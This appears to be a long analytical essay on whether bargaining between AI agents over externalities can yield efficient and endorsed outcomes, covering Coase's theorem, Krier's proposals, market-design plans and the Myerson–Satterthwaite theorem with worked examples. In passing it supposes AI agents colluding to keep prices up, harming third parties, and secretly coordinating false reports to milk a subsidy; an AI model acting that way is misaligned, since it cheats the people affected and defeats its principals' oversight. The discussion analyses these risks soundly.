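# Why bargaining among AI agents may fail to produce outcomes humans would endorse

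## What Coase argued, and how a bargain can go wrong

Coasean bargaining is a way of settling conflicts over a resource, such as clean air, quiet or radio spectrum, by voluntary payment between the people affected. The law first defines whether the polluter may pollute or the neighbour may forbid it, and whoever lacks the right can offer to buy it. It is named after Ronald Coase, a British economist who won the 1991 Nobel prize in economics. Many economists have thought such bargaining has little practical use, because finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement often costs more than the deal is worth.

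AI agents have revived interest in Coase's idea. An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, in this case by making, accepting and refusing offers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect such agents to cut the costs of making deals dramatically, but they leave open whether people would be better off. That depends on whether the agents' bargains are efficient and whether the people affected would accept them, and a bargain can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

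### Coase's argument

An externality is an effect of someone's action on others that the actor neither pays for nor is paid for. Factory smoke is the usual example. Before Coase, most economists followed Arthur Pigou, who had analysed such harms in the 1920s, and concluded that the state should make the factory owner pay for the damage, tax the smoke or keep factories out of residential districts. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase argued that this was the wrong way to frame the problem. A ban on smoke protects the neighbours but harms the factory owner, so he thought the economic task was to avoid the more serious harm.

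Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. A third steer would trample an extra $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, so keeping the third means giving up that $3. The steer costs him $3 in both cases, and he keeps it only if it earns more than that. The herd is therefore the same size under either rule, and the law affects only who pays whom.

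Bargains can also change what the victim does. Suppose the farmer makes a $2 yearly profit from a field where the cattle do $3 of damage, and the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage. The cattle-raiser would pay anything under $3 to have the field left unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. Discussing a variant of this case, Coase said the price would depend on how shrewdly the two men bargained, and would affect their incomes but not how the land was used.

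George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, turned this reasoning into "the Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, gives a careful modern version, in which rational parties who face no transaction costs will put resources to efficient use however the law first distributes the rights. He separates this efficiency claim from the stronger invariance claim that the parties will settle on the same use whoever starts with the right. Invariance needs further assumptions, including that people's wealth does not limit what they can offer. Medema found dozens of statements of the theorem, many inconsistent with one another, and no generally accepted formal proof. Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, proves one version and shows that certain others are false.

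### A factory and its neighbour

Suppose a factory owner gains 1,000 from production that emits smoke, the smoke costs one neighbour 600, and a filter that removes all of it costs 300. Before any payment passes between them, and with the owner buying the filter, the possibilities are these:

| What happens | Factory owner | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factory runs without a filter | 1,000 | −600 | 400 |
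| The factory shuts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The factory runs with a filter | 700 | 0 | 700 |

The filter is plainly the best use of the pair's money.

If the owner has the right to emit and no deal is made, the owner keeps 1,000 and the neighbour loses 600. The neighbour would pay up to 600 to be rid of the smoke, and the owner would fit the filter for anything above 300. Economists call the most a buyer will pay and the least a seller will accept their reservation prices. The difference between them, 300, is the gains from trade, which a deal divides between the two parties. At a price of 450, the owner ends with 1,150 and the neighbour with −450, so each is 150 better off than without the deal.

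If the neighbour instead has the right to clean air, the owner could try to buy permission to emit, but the neighbour would want at least 600 and the filter costs only 300. So the owner pays for the filter and owes the neighbour nothing. The owner ends with 700 and the neighbour with 0.

The filter goes in and the total is 700 under both laws, as the theorem implies. But the first law leaves the neighbour 450 poorer and the owner 450 richer than the second does.

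An efficient bargain may also leave the air dirty. If the filter cost 700, it would cost more than the harm it prevents, and letting the smoke continue would give the better total (400 against 300). A neighbour with the right to clean air would then sell permission to emit for between 600 and 700. Without that right, the neighbour could not offer enough to pay for a filter and would put up with the smoke without compensation.

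### Zero transaction costs as a benchmark

All this assumes that bargaining is free, an assumption Coase called "very unrealistic" in the same article. People have to find someone to deal with, tell them the terms on offer, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side is keeping to it. The costs of doing these things are called transaction costs.

When trading costs are large, who holds the right at the start affects how people use the resource as well as who pays. Hazlett (2012), in *The Anticommons in HD*, gives the example of a right worth 40 to one party and 100 to another, with a cost of 75 to trade it. If the law first gives the right to the party who values it at 40, moving it would create 60 and cost 75, so it stays where it is and the 60 is lost. If trading cost only 10, the right would change hands. Much of the hope for AI agents is that they will lower trading costs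 enough for such bargains to happen.

Coase used the world of zero transaction costs as a starting point for analysis, not as a description of the real world. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), he called the theorem a "stepping stone" towards the study of economies with transaction costs. In *Coase on Being Misunderstood*, Pollock quotes a complaint from Coase's 1988 book that people kept calling the world of zero transaction costs "Coasian", when it was the one he had hoped to persuade economists to leave.

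Coase's worked examples have two parties, and he also doubted that bargaining would work among large numbers of people. In a 1959 essay on radio frequencies, which Hazlett quotes, he wrote that when many people are involved "the argument for the institution of property rights is weakened" and the argument for general regulation grows stronger. He made the same concession in his 1960 article about ordinary smoke, which drifts over whole districts, but added that regulation is costly too and that economists tended to overrate it. Harold Demsetz, another economist of property rights, was less willing to concede the point. According to Hazlett, Demsetz held that the affected owners can always merge into one, and that if they don't, the harm was not worth the cost of removing. This assumes that owners who fail to merge are deterred by the cost rather than by each other's demands.

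What the Coase theorem implies about AI agents depends on what counts as a transaction cost. If the term covers every reason a worthwhile deal might fail, the theorem is true by definition, and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called it a tautology in 1968. But agents that only make searching and haggling easier would not bring transaction costs in this broad sense close to zero. On the narrower meaning given above, agents may well make transaction costs very low, but whether good deals would follow is an open question. The narrower meaning is more useful because evidence can help answer that question.

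### Efficient, and endorsed

An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the original example, smoke without a filter is not Pareto efficient, since a filter at a price of 450 would leave both sides better off. Once the filter is installed, the outcome is efficient at any price, because changing the price takes from one side exactly what it gives to the other. This is true whether the neighbour pays 599 or pays nothing because the law protects clean air.

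Pareto efficiency therefore cannot settle which of these results is fair. Crooked Timber's *Economics as a moral science* (2013) points out that the criterion ignores how welfare is distributed and does not address whether the starting point was legitimate. Coase set fairness aside in a parenthesis, writing that if transactions were costless, all that would matter, "questions of equity apart", is that rights are well defined and legal results predictable.

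For AI bargaining, people endorse an outcome if those affected would accept it knowing the terms and the alternatives. An agent's acceptance of an offer is not enough, because the principal may not know what the agent gave away, and some of the people affected may have had no agent representing them. The outcome need not be everybody's favourite. A neighbour who pays 450 for the filter may accept the deal as the best on offer if she knows that the law permits the smoke and that the factory owner would not have gone much lower. She may also think it outrageous to have to pay for clean air at all. Whether she then endorses the outcome depends on whether a different law counts as one of the alternatives, and people who disagree about Coasean bargaining often disagree about that.

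### Four ways to fail

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. They add that an agent can be perfectly faithful to its principal and still end up in conflict if the principals' interests diverge. For bargaining, it is more convenient to sort failures by what happens to the deal. In the earlier example, with the 300 filter and the owner's right to emit, suppose an AI agent now bargains for each side.

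The agents may fail to make a good deal. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives a simple example from the licensing of creative work. One agent is told to offer a discount only after three refusals, and the other is told to walk away after two. They will never agree, however much both principals would gain. That is easy to fix, but private information is harder to deal with. The owner's agent does not know that the neighbour's limit is 600, so it guesses 900 and holds out for 700. The smoke continues, and the 300 of gains from trade is lost.

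An agent may also make a deal that its own principal would reject. Suppose the neighbour's agent, told to get rid of the smoke, agrees to that price of 700. The filter goes in, the total is 700 as before, and the outcome is Pareto efficient. But the neighbour has paid 700 to avoid a harm of 600, and would have been better off without an agent. Less obvious mistakes are probably more common. At a price of 590 the neighbour gains 10, and might be content until she learned that the owner would have accepted 310. Testing only for efficiency would not reveal either mistake.

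A deal can also suit both principals and harm a third party. Suppose the owner can, for 100, pipe the fumes to the far side of a hill, where they cost a village 800. The neighbour pays the owner 200 to do this. The owner gains 100 and the neighbour gains 400, so they prefer this deal to the filter, which offers them only 300 to share. But the total, including the village's loss, falls from 400 to 100. Skilful agents would find this deal sooner than clumsy ones. The collusion that Hammond and colleagues describe is similar when sellers' agents learn to keep prices up, because the customers bear the harm, as the village does.

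Finally, the parties may agree on a good deal and not keep it. If most of the filter's 300 cost comes from running it, an owner who has already taken the neighbour's 450 saves money by switching it off at night. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a similar problem on a larger scale, among firms whose automation harms one another. The firms would gain from a pact to limit automation, but none can observe or verify how far its rivals have automated, and each does better by automating more whatever the others do. This remains true even if negotiating the pact costs nothing. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops a possible remedy, in which self-interested AI agents negotiate and carry out contracts themselves. Without some such remedy, a neighbour who expects the owner to switch the filter off will not pay for it, and no deal will be made.

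## The case for letting AI agents bargain over rights and resources

Supporters of AI bargaining know that private deals of the kind Coase described are rare. They think this is mainly because such deals cost too much to arrange, and that AI agents will soon arrange them for almost nothing. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay by Seb Krier, takes this idea furthest. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He describes agents that artificial general intelligence would make possible, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

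Krier begins with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that officials who write one rule for a whole city can't know what each household wants, or how badly, because much of this comes out only when people have to choose. He also draws on Elinor Ostrom, who documented how communities govern shared fisheries and forests with their own local rules. People can evidently settle such conflicts themselves when negotiating is easy enough. Usually it isn't, so governments have imposed bans and required permits, which Krier considers clumsy and easy for special interests to capture.

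### A price for using the street

In Krier's scheme, each person has an agent that learns their preferences through many conversations. It might learn that you will put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or that you would share a car to work if it added less than ten minutes to the trip. The agent shares these preferences with other agents when they are relevant and makes deals based on them.

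His main example is a street where a child has asthma. When a delivery truck's agent plans a route, the residents' agents quote it a "clean air fee" for bringing diesel fumes into the street. The truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of going another way and takes the cheaper option.

A made-up example shows why he prefers this to a ban. Suppose each passing truck does 2p of harm to each of 100 households, or £2 in all. Two drivers want to use the street, and a detour would cost one £5 and the other £1.

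| Rule | Truck with a £5 detour | Truck with a £1 detour | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on trucks | Detour, £5 | Detour, £1 | £6 |
| Open street | Drives through, £2 of harm | Drives through, £2 of harm | £4 |
| Fee of £2 | Drives through, £2 of harm | Detour, £1 | £3 |

The fee leads each truck to take the route with the lowest total cost. The fee is not part of that total, because it only moves money from the truck's owner to the residents. An official who knew all these figures could direct the trucks equally well, but Krier argues that no official would know them.

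*Scaling Trust* (2026), a research plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), uses Krier's example of the street and notes that no one would draft a contract over £0.02 of pollution. Agents could draft one and change the price from one trip to the next. If a neighbour in labour needed the fastest route to hospital, Krier would expect everyone's agents to drop the price to nothing, or even pay to clear the road for her.

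Cheap bargaining would also help people act together. Suppose a factory's plan to raise its emissions would cost each of 10,000 residents £300. Few of them would hire a lawyer over £300, though the total harm would be £3 million. Krier imagines the residents' agents forming a coalition "in a nanosecond" and naming a single price. The factory would then go ahead only if the extra emissions were worth more to it than that price. He thinks poor districts would gain most, because polluters now meet the least resistance there.

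He applies the same reasoning to airlines, which can't tell a life-threatening nut allergy from a mild one and so set one rule for everyone. Agents could report how much each passenger minds, and the airline could adjust. But this works only if the agents report honestly, since a passenger with a mild allergy might gain by exaggerating it. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* extends the idea to creative work. Creators would keep their work in personal data stores, and AI agents would manage access and enforce the creators' terms.

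Krier would let willingness to pay settle commercial matters such as delivery routes, but on questions of community values he would give each person an equal vote regardless of wealth. His examples leave the boundary unclear. In one he lists the character of a neighbourhood among the matters for equal votes, yet in another a property developer pays homeowners to accept an ugly building.

### Which costs fall, and who supplies the agents

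Shahidi and colleagues write mainly about ordinary markets, such as those for goods, homes and jobs, and are more cautious than Krier. They expect agents to lower transaction costs of every kind, from learning prices to checking compliance. An agent needs computing power but none of its user's time, so it can haggle with many sellers at once and continue for months. For example, it might start looking in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

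Agents could also make it practical to use market rules that people have found too laborious. One is the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a simple version, each worker applies to their favourite employer, and each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others. Rejected workers apply to their next choice, and this repeats until every worker is either matched or out of options. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they have, and no worker could have done better by lying about their preferences. Everyone has to rank a long list of options, but an agent could work out the ranking from a person's description of what they want in ordinary language.

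Shahidi and colleagues argue that people will use agents either to make better decisions or to make similar or even worse ones with much less effort. So if millions of people adopt agents, that won't show that the agents strike good deals.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be adopted first where the stakes are high and people already pay intermediaries, as in housing and job search. Through an agent, a family that buys a home once a decade could draw on the experience of millions of sales. By contrast, trades on Krier's street are worth pennies. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on their chapter, Rothschild suggests that low-value, frequent trades may become worthwhile later, once businesses have rebuilt their systems around agents.

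Some preferences are also harder for an agent to learn than others. Someone selling a home mostly cares about the price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the local schools. Krier's agents would have to know how much their users mind noise, fumes and traffic in many different situations, which looks more like learning a buyer's preferences than a seller's.

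The firms that supply the agents will influence the deals too. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a bring-your-own agent, which a user takes from one website to another, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent may perform better on that site because it has the platform's data, but it may also steer customers towards whatever suits the platform. Rothschild expects consumers to end up with agents they control, but warns that platforms could restrict communication with outside agents and so keep a disproportionate share of the gains.

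### New costs from cheap bargaining

When AI can write a tailored cover letter for every job, each applicant has reason to send more applications. Employers then receive many more and find it harder to pick the right person. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion, which is itself an externality, and expect platforms to respond with charges and limits. Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, already lets website owners charge AI agents for collecting their pages. Shahidi and colleagues compare this to Pigou's remedy of charging people for the harm they impose on others. Coasean bargaining among agents may therefore need some Pigouvian charges to stay manageable.

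A charge can also restore information that is lost when messages take little effort to send. A reader who replied to Krier on the Cosmos Institute website pointed out that the effort a person puts into something can be useful evidence that they really want it. An application from an agent that can send a thousand of them gives an employer no such evidence.

Easier searching does not guarantee lower prices either. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not. Shahidi and colleagues think sellers may respond to capable agents by making prices harder to compare. Sellers may also learn enough about customers from the agents to charge them different prices, which can help some and hurt others.

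Bargaining is also vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many false identities. On Krier's street, somebody posing as 50 households could collect 50 fees of 2p from every truck that passed. Platforms can require people to log in, but a banned user can open another account. Shahidi and colleagues discuss "proof of personhood" as an alternative, including a scheme that scans people's irises to check that each account belongs to a different human. Such checks would need very wide adoption to solve the problem.

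### Designing the market

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask how to design a market for agents before one forms by accident. Like Krier, they all work at Google DeepMind. They expect agents, by default, to form a vast economy closely tied to the human one, where problems could spread faster than people could react. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers have linked to automated trading.

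Their main addition to Krier's case is a way to give people equal bargaining power. Each user would receive the same amount of a special currency, which the agents would spend on shared resources such as computing power or access to data. This follows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" for a fair division is passed if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover currency than their own.

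Suppose two users start with 100 credits each and want the same holiday flat. Ignoring rent, the flat is worth 80 credits to the first user and 40 to the second. The first user's agent pays the second user's agent 30 credits to give way. The first user now has the flat and 70 credits, which together are worth 150 credits to her, so she wouldn't swap them for the second user's 130. The second user wouldn't swap either, because the flat and 70 credits would be worth only 110 to him. He can spend his extra 30 credits on something he cares about more.

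Equal budgets prevent a rich user from using their wealth to outbid a poor one. But Tomašev and colleagues admit that a more capable agent may still bid more skilfully, and that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one.

The proposal also includes safeguards for the agents' dealings. A buyer's agent could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that it can afford a purchase without revealing its whole budget. This stops the seller from basing the price on the budget, but it also leaves the seller guessing how much the buyer would pay. Automated monitors would watch the market and freeze suspicious transactions, and human experts would review only the most difficult cases. Small trials would come first, such as running a university's energy grid or sharing out water in a farming district.

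ARIA's plan deals mainly with trust. ARIA says useful agents must know what their users want, be capable enough for the task, and coordinate with others who have different aims and information. It leaves the first two requirements mostly to industry and concentrates on coordination, which it thinks can improve even while agents are "stupid" and "misaligned".

Cryptography and secure hardware could let an agent bind itself to a future action in a way that others can check. In one of ARIA's examples, you share your financial history with a lender, which makes its decision and then proves to you that it has deleted the data. The same approach might help with the factory filter. The neighbour could put her 450 in a locked account, and software could pay it out monthly as long as a sensor showed the filter running. The factory owner might then tamper with the sensor, and ARIA wants research on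 how agents can tell whether a reading is authentic.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme now has nearly £50 million in funding. Its main test, an "Arena" in Britain, is due to open early in 2027. Agents there will run organisations that sell real products and services, and some teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA has identified risks in its approach, including that agents skilled in cryptography could collude against humans.

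### What Krier concedes

Krier accepts that bargaining can't decide who should have the right in the first place, and calls that decision "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". His clean air fee assumes that residents may charge trucks for entering the street. If the trucks had a right to pass, the residents would bear the £2 of harm from the truck whose detour would cost £5, and would have to pay the other truck at least £1 to stay away. Both trucks would take the same routes as under the fee, but the residents would be at least £3 worse off.

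Krier also grants that wealth can change which deals people make. A poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash right away. Krier would start from the rights that existing law provides and leave changes to democratic politics, which he hopes agents will improve.

Bargaining cannot address every danger. Someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen will not negotiate a price with the likely victims, and Krier says the state must prevent such acts. He also wants the state to enforce contracts. If a delivery company's agent accepts the clean air fee and the company then refuses to pay, a court must be able to make it pay.

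An agent would serve its user only within the law and its provider's terms. Krier expects competition to drive out agents that serve their users badly, because switching to another will be very easy. Competition is less likely to do this on a platform that admits only its own agent. Krier also concedes that designing an agent aligned with its user, and showing that it is, will be "the hardest part".

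Krier offers remedies for several familiar objections. He proposes a bargaining club and an option fee to deal with holdouts, and publicly funded "agent vouchers" for people who couldn't otherwise afford an agent. He expects the cost to fall quickly anyway, so that work that lawyers now charge $10,000 for might one day cost pennies.

### What would have to be true

The optimists' case depends on four claims about bargaining and agents. If all four were true, agents could settle many conflicts efficiently, though people who objected to the initial assignment of rights might still reject the results.

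The most basic claim is that worthwhile deals fail mainly because negotiating costs too much. Researchers can test this by letting agents exchange offers at almost no cost when both sides could gain. If many of those deals still fail, something else is getting in the way. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, an economic model of automation, the obstacle is that part of the harm from automation falls on other firms outside the bargain, so firms automate too much even if every worker has an agent to bargain with her employer.

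Agents must also be loyal to the people they represent. A test could give an agent a private limit and clear instructions, then check whether it follows both and how much of the gains from trade it wins. Rothschild adds that researchers should compare agents with real people, who bargain imperfectly and are often unsure what they want. He also thinks an agent that can complete a deal needs a harder test than one that only suggests options. To find out whether users endorse the results, researchers would have to tell them what the other side would have accepted.

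Everyone affected needs an agent, and the agents need to be similarly capable. For any deal, researchers can list the people it harms and check which of them had no agent, like the village behind the hill in the earlier example. They can test for unequal ability by having two agents swap sides and bargain again. If the stronger agent gets better terms for whichever side it represents, the result depends partly on who could get that agent.

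Finally, the parties must keep their agreements. Researchers can test this by giving an agent a chance to profit from breaking its promise after the other side has paid, and seeing which safeguards stop it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* introduces CT-Bench, a benchmark for studying whether contracts, ranging from formal specifications to ordinary language, help self-interested agents cooperate.

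## The objection from private information

Krier blames most failed deals on the cost of negotiating, but a deal can also fail because each side hides how much it stands to gain. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that when neither side knows the other's reservation price, every method of bargaining will usually miss some worthwhile deals, even if bargaining costs nothing.

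Their theorem covers trade between one buyer and one seller, so it applies to the factory filter. If the smoke is permitted, the neighbour is the buyer and the factory owner is the seller. The harm is still 600 and the filter still costs 300, but now each side knows only its own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. The two figures are independent, so knowing one gives no clue to the other.

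### Four conditions

The theorem concerns four things that one might want from a set of bargaining rules.

The rules should be efficient, meaning that the filter goes in if and only if the harm exceeds the cost. If the filter costs 300, it should go in when the harm is 600 but not when the harm is 200.

Bargaining rules should be incentive compatible, meaning that each party does best by reporting its true figure if the other does the same. Splitting the difference fails this test. Suppose a mediator sets the price of a filter halfway between the two sides' reports. If both report honestly, 600 for the neighbour and 300 for the other side, she pays 450. If she reports 400 instead, the filter still goes in and she pays only 350.

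Participation should be voluntary, so each party, knowing its own figure but not the other's, must expect to do at least as well by bargaining as by refusing. A rule that charged every neighbour 100 to take part would fail, because a neighbour who suffers only 50 of harm would stay away.

Finally, the budget should balance. If the neighbour pays 300 and the owner receives 600, somebody else has to find the other 300.

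Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rules can meet all four conditions if the two figures are independent, each could fall anywhere in its range, and the ranges overlap. Any three are possible. For example, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found rules that meet all of them except voluntary participation. Efficient, incentive-compatible solutions therefore exist, but somebody has to subsidise them or force people to take part. People sometimes overstate the theorem. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which compares people and language models as negotiators, describes it as ruling out any efficient, incentive-compatible solution.

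The theorem also covers real bargaining, where the parties make offers and bluff instead of reporting honestly to a mediator, because of the revelation principle. Suppose each side has worked out its best way of bluffing against the other. They could instead tell a mediator their true figures and have the mediator bluff for both of them in the same way. Neither would gain by lying to the mediator, since that would only replace their best bluff with a different one. So some honest procedure can achieve any result that bluffing can, and if no honest procedure meets the four conditions, bluffing can't meet them either. The mediator does the same thing as two loyal AI agents that know their principals' true figures and bargain as well as they can.

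### Why the conditions conflict

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) sets out the clearest proof, which starts with an efficient rule and looks for prices that reward honesty. The neighbour understates her harm because her report affects what she pays. To remove this incentive, the mediator can charge her the owner's reported cost of 300 whenever she reports a higher figure. Understating her harm then no longer lowers the price and might lose her a filter she wants. Overstating it might commit her to paying more than the filter is worth to her.

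By the same reasoning, the owner should receive the neighbour's reported harm of 600. Both sides now tell the truth, and the filter is installed. The neighbour and the owner each gain 300, but the filter creates only 300 in total, so the mediator must supply the other 300. Under this rule, the mediator's deficit on every deal equals the whole gain from trade.

The mediator could charge a fixed fee for taking part to recover the money, which would not affect anyone's reasons for honesty, but some people would refuse to pay. A neighbour who suffers no harm would refuse any fee because she expects to gain nothing from the bargaining, and an owner whose filter costs 1,000 would refuse too. The mediator can't exempt only these people, because everyone else would then claim to be one of them.

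Other efficient, incentive-compatible rules can't avoid the deficit either. For honesty to be a neighbour's best choice, she must expect a slightly greater gain if her harm is slightly greater, and her chance of getting the filter determines how much greater. Efficiency fixes those chances, so all such rules give each party the same expected gain, apart from a fixed sum like the fee. When the ranges overlap only partly, the mediator can charge everyone something, but Ausubel and colleagues show that the fees never cover the deficit.

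Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that the smallest subsidy that would be enough is ∫F(t)(1 − G(t))dt over the range where the figures overlap, where F(t) is the chance that the cost is below t and G(t) is the chance that the harm is below t. In units of 1,000, both figures run from 0 to 1, and the subsidy is ∫t(1 − t)dt, or 1/6. The average gain from trade is also 1/6, because the harm exceeds the cost half the time, by an average of 1/3 when it does. In the filter example, the subsidy and the average gain are therefore both about 167.

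Krier's "bargaining club" for homeowners faces the same difficulty. Each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept from a developer, and Krier argues that honesty is the best strategy because padding the number doesn't raise anyone's payout. But if the club had only one member, her number would be the club's offer, so she would gain by padding it. Rules can make honesty the best strategy, but then some mutually beneficial deals must fail or somebody must cover a deficit.

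### How much is lost

Without a subsidy, even the best rules must block some worthwhile deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that when each side's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the deals that go ahead must have an average gain of at least 1/2. If every worthwhile deal went ahead, the average would be only 1/3. Dropping the deals with the smallest gains raises the average with the least loss of total gain. If only deals with a gain above k go ahead, their average gain is (1 + 2k)/3, which reaches 1/2 when k is 1/4.

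Under the best voluntary, self-financing rule, the filter is installed only when the harm exceeds the cost by at least 250. If g is the harm minus the cost, in thousands, the expected gain is ∫g(1 − g)dg from 1/4 to 1, or 9/64, which is 84% of the 1/6 available. The rule blocks 44% of worthwhile deals, but they are the least valuable ones.

A simple auction in Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) achieves this. The buyer and seller each submit a sealed offer, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. Otherwise they don't trade.

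Suppose the owner expects the neighbour's offer to be equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/12 and 3/4. If the owner asks for a, the chance of a deal is (3/4 − a)/(2/3). When there is a deal, the neighbour's offer is on average halfway between a and 3/4, so the average price is 3a/4 + 3/16. An owner with cost c therefore chooses a to maximise

(3/4 − a)(3a/4 + 3/16 − c).

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = 2c/3 + 1/4. The owner's asking price is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/4 and 11/12. A neighbour who expects this, and whose harm is h, chooses her offer b to maximise

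(b − 1/4)(h − 3b/4 − 1/16),

which gives b = 2h/3 + 1/12. Her offers run from 1/12 to 3/4, as the owner expected, so each side's shading is the best reply to the other's. Her offer reaches the owner's asking price exactly when h exceeds c by 1/4.

An owner whose filter costs 300 asks for 450, with these results:

| Neighbour's harm | Neighbour's offer | Result | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
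| 400 | 350 | No deal | 100 lost |
| 500 | 417 | No deal | 200 lost |
| 600 | 483 | Filter at a price of 467 | 300 shared |
| 900 | 683 | Filter at a price of 567 | 600 shared |

When the harm was 500, each side made the best offer it could with what it knew. So AI agents that miss a worthwhile deal have not necessarily bargained badly. In a uniform example like this one, the fair standard for two agents that each bargain hard is 84% of the available gain.

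A posted price does surprisingly well by comparison. If the two sides could only accept or refuse a price of 500, they would secure 1/8, or 75% of the gain, without negotiating. More generally, McAfee (2007) proved in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that some fixed price loses at most half the gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

### Why faster bargaining does not help

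The theorem still applies even though AI agents could exchange a thousand offers in the time a person takes to write one, because each side still has a reason to mislead the other. Ausubel and colleagues point out that it covers bargaining over many rounds as well as a single exchange of offers. If delay makes a deal worth less, agreeing late wastes part of the gain, just as sometimes failing to agree does.

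Delay can also convey information. An owner whose filter costs 300 has more profit at stake than one whose filter costs 500, so a long refusal to settle suggests a high cost. Cramton (1984), in an earlier article also called *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found that the parties in such a model reveal their information gradually, and faster when they lose more from delay. The more AI agents reduce the losses from waiting, the less each side can learn from the other's patience.

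Even reaching 84% requires both sides to treat failed talks as final. When the owner asks for 450 and the neighbour offers 417, each can work out from the other's offer that the true figures are 300 and 500. Both then know they have missed a deal worth 200, yet the rules require them to walk away. If they had expected to reopen the talks, they would have made different offers. Agents that can always start another round may therefore do worse than agents that can bind themselves to a single sealed offer.

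### Paying for honesty

The most direct way round the theorem is for an outsider to pay the deficit. In the example, this would take an average of 167 per negotiation, as much as the value the bargaining creates. The money wouldn't be wasted, since it would go to the neighbour and the owner, but Segal and Whinston (2013) note in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* that a benevolent mediator willing to provide it is usually not available.

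AI agents probably make this solution harder to use. If the neighbour reported a harm of 1,000 and the owner reported a cost of 0, the neighbour would pay nothing and the owner would receive 1,000 from the subsidy. Two people can already agree to cheat like this, but two agents that can exchange private messages could do it in every negotiation.

A company that controls the only channel for bargaining is more likely to charge the parties than to subsidise them. In the uniform example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker maximising its profit would allow only deals with a gain of at least 500. By their formula, these deals produce half the possible gain, and the broker keeps half of that, so the neighbour and the owner share a quarter of the possible gain. This is a reason to worry about platforms that admit only their own agents.

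### Knowing that the deal is worthwhile

The theorem does not apply when both sides know that they should trade. If the harm is certainly at least 500 and the cost certainly at most 400, both sides will always accept a fixed price of 450. The theorem can also fail to apply when each figure has only a few possible values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. At a price of 2, which either side may refuse, every worthwhile trade happens. But if there is even a small chance of values in between, no rule can achieve this.

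AI agents could make this escape more common by predicting each side's figure from thousands of similar deals. Better predictions help even when the ranges still overlap. If both sides knew that the harm and the cost each lay between 400 and 500, and the figures were still independent and uniformly distributed, the average loss under the best rule would be a tenth of what it was before.

A gap between the ranges may not be enough to guarantee a deal if one side has more bargaining power. Suppose the owner can name a final price and knows only that the harm is between 500 and 600, with every figure equally likely. If the filter costs 450, the owner does best to ask for 525, and the neighbour refuses a quarter of the time. If the filter costs 400 or less, the owner asks for 500 and always gets a deal. Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, prove more generally that when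 the gap is large enough, bargaining is efficient regardless of who owns the right or who has the bargaining power, as the Coase theorem implies.

Good predictions can also make deals harder to endorse. If an owner's agent correctly guesses that the neighbour will pay at most 600, it can insist on 599. The owner then gets almost all the gain from the deal because the agent knew so much about the neighbour.

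### Betting on related values

In practice, the harm to the neighbour and the cost of the filter may not be independent, since a factory that makes a lot of smoke might do more harm and also need a more expensive filter. McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, showed that bargaining can then be efficient under certain conditions, because the mediator can use one side's report to check the other's.

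The check works like a bet. Suppose the harm and the cost can each be high or low, and they match three times out of four. A neighbour who reports a low harm must accept a bet that pays her 100 if the owner's cost is low and costs her 300 if it is high. If her harm is low, she breaks even on average. If it is high, she expects to lose 200, which may be more than she could save by lying.

If the figures match only 55% of the time, deterring her just as strongly would take a bet in which she could win 900 or lose 1,100. Few people would risk 1,100 to settle a dispute over 600 of harm, and some could not pay if they lost. Agents with plenty of data could estimate the correlation better than people can, but the principals would still bear the losses.

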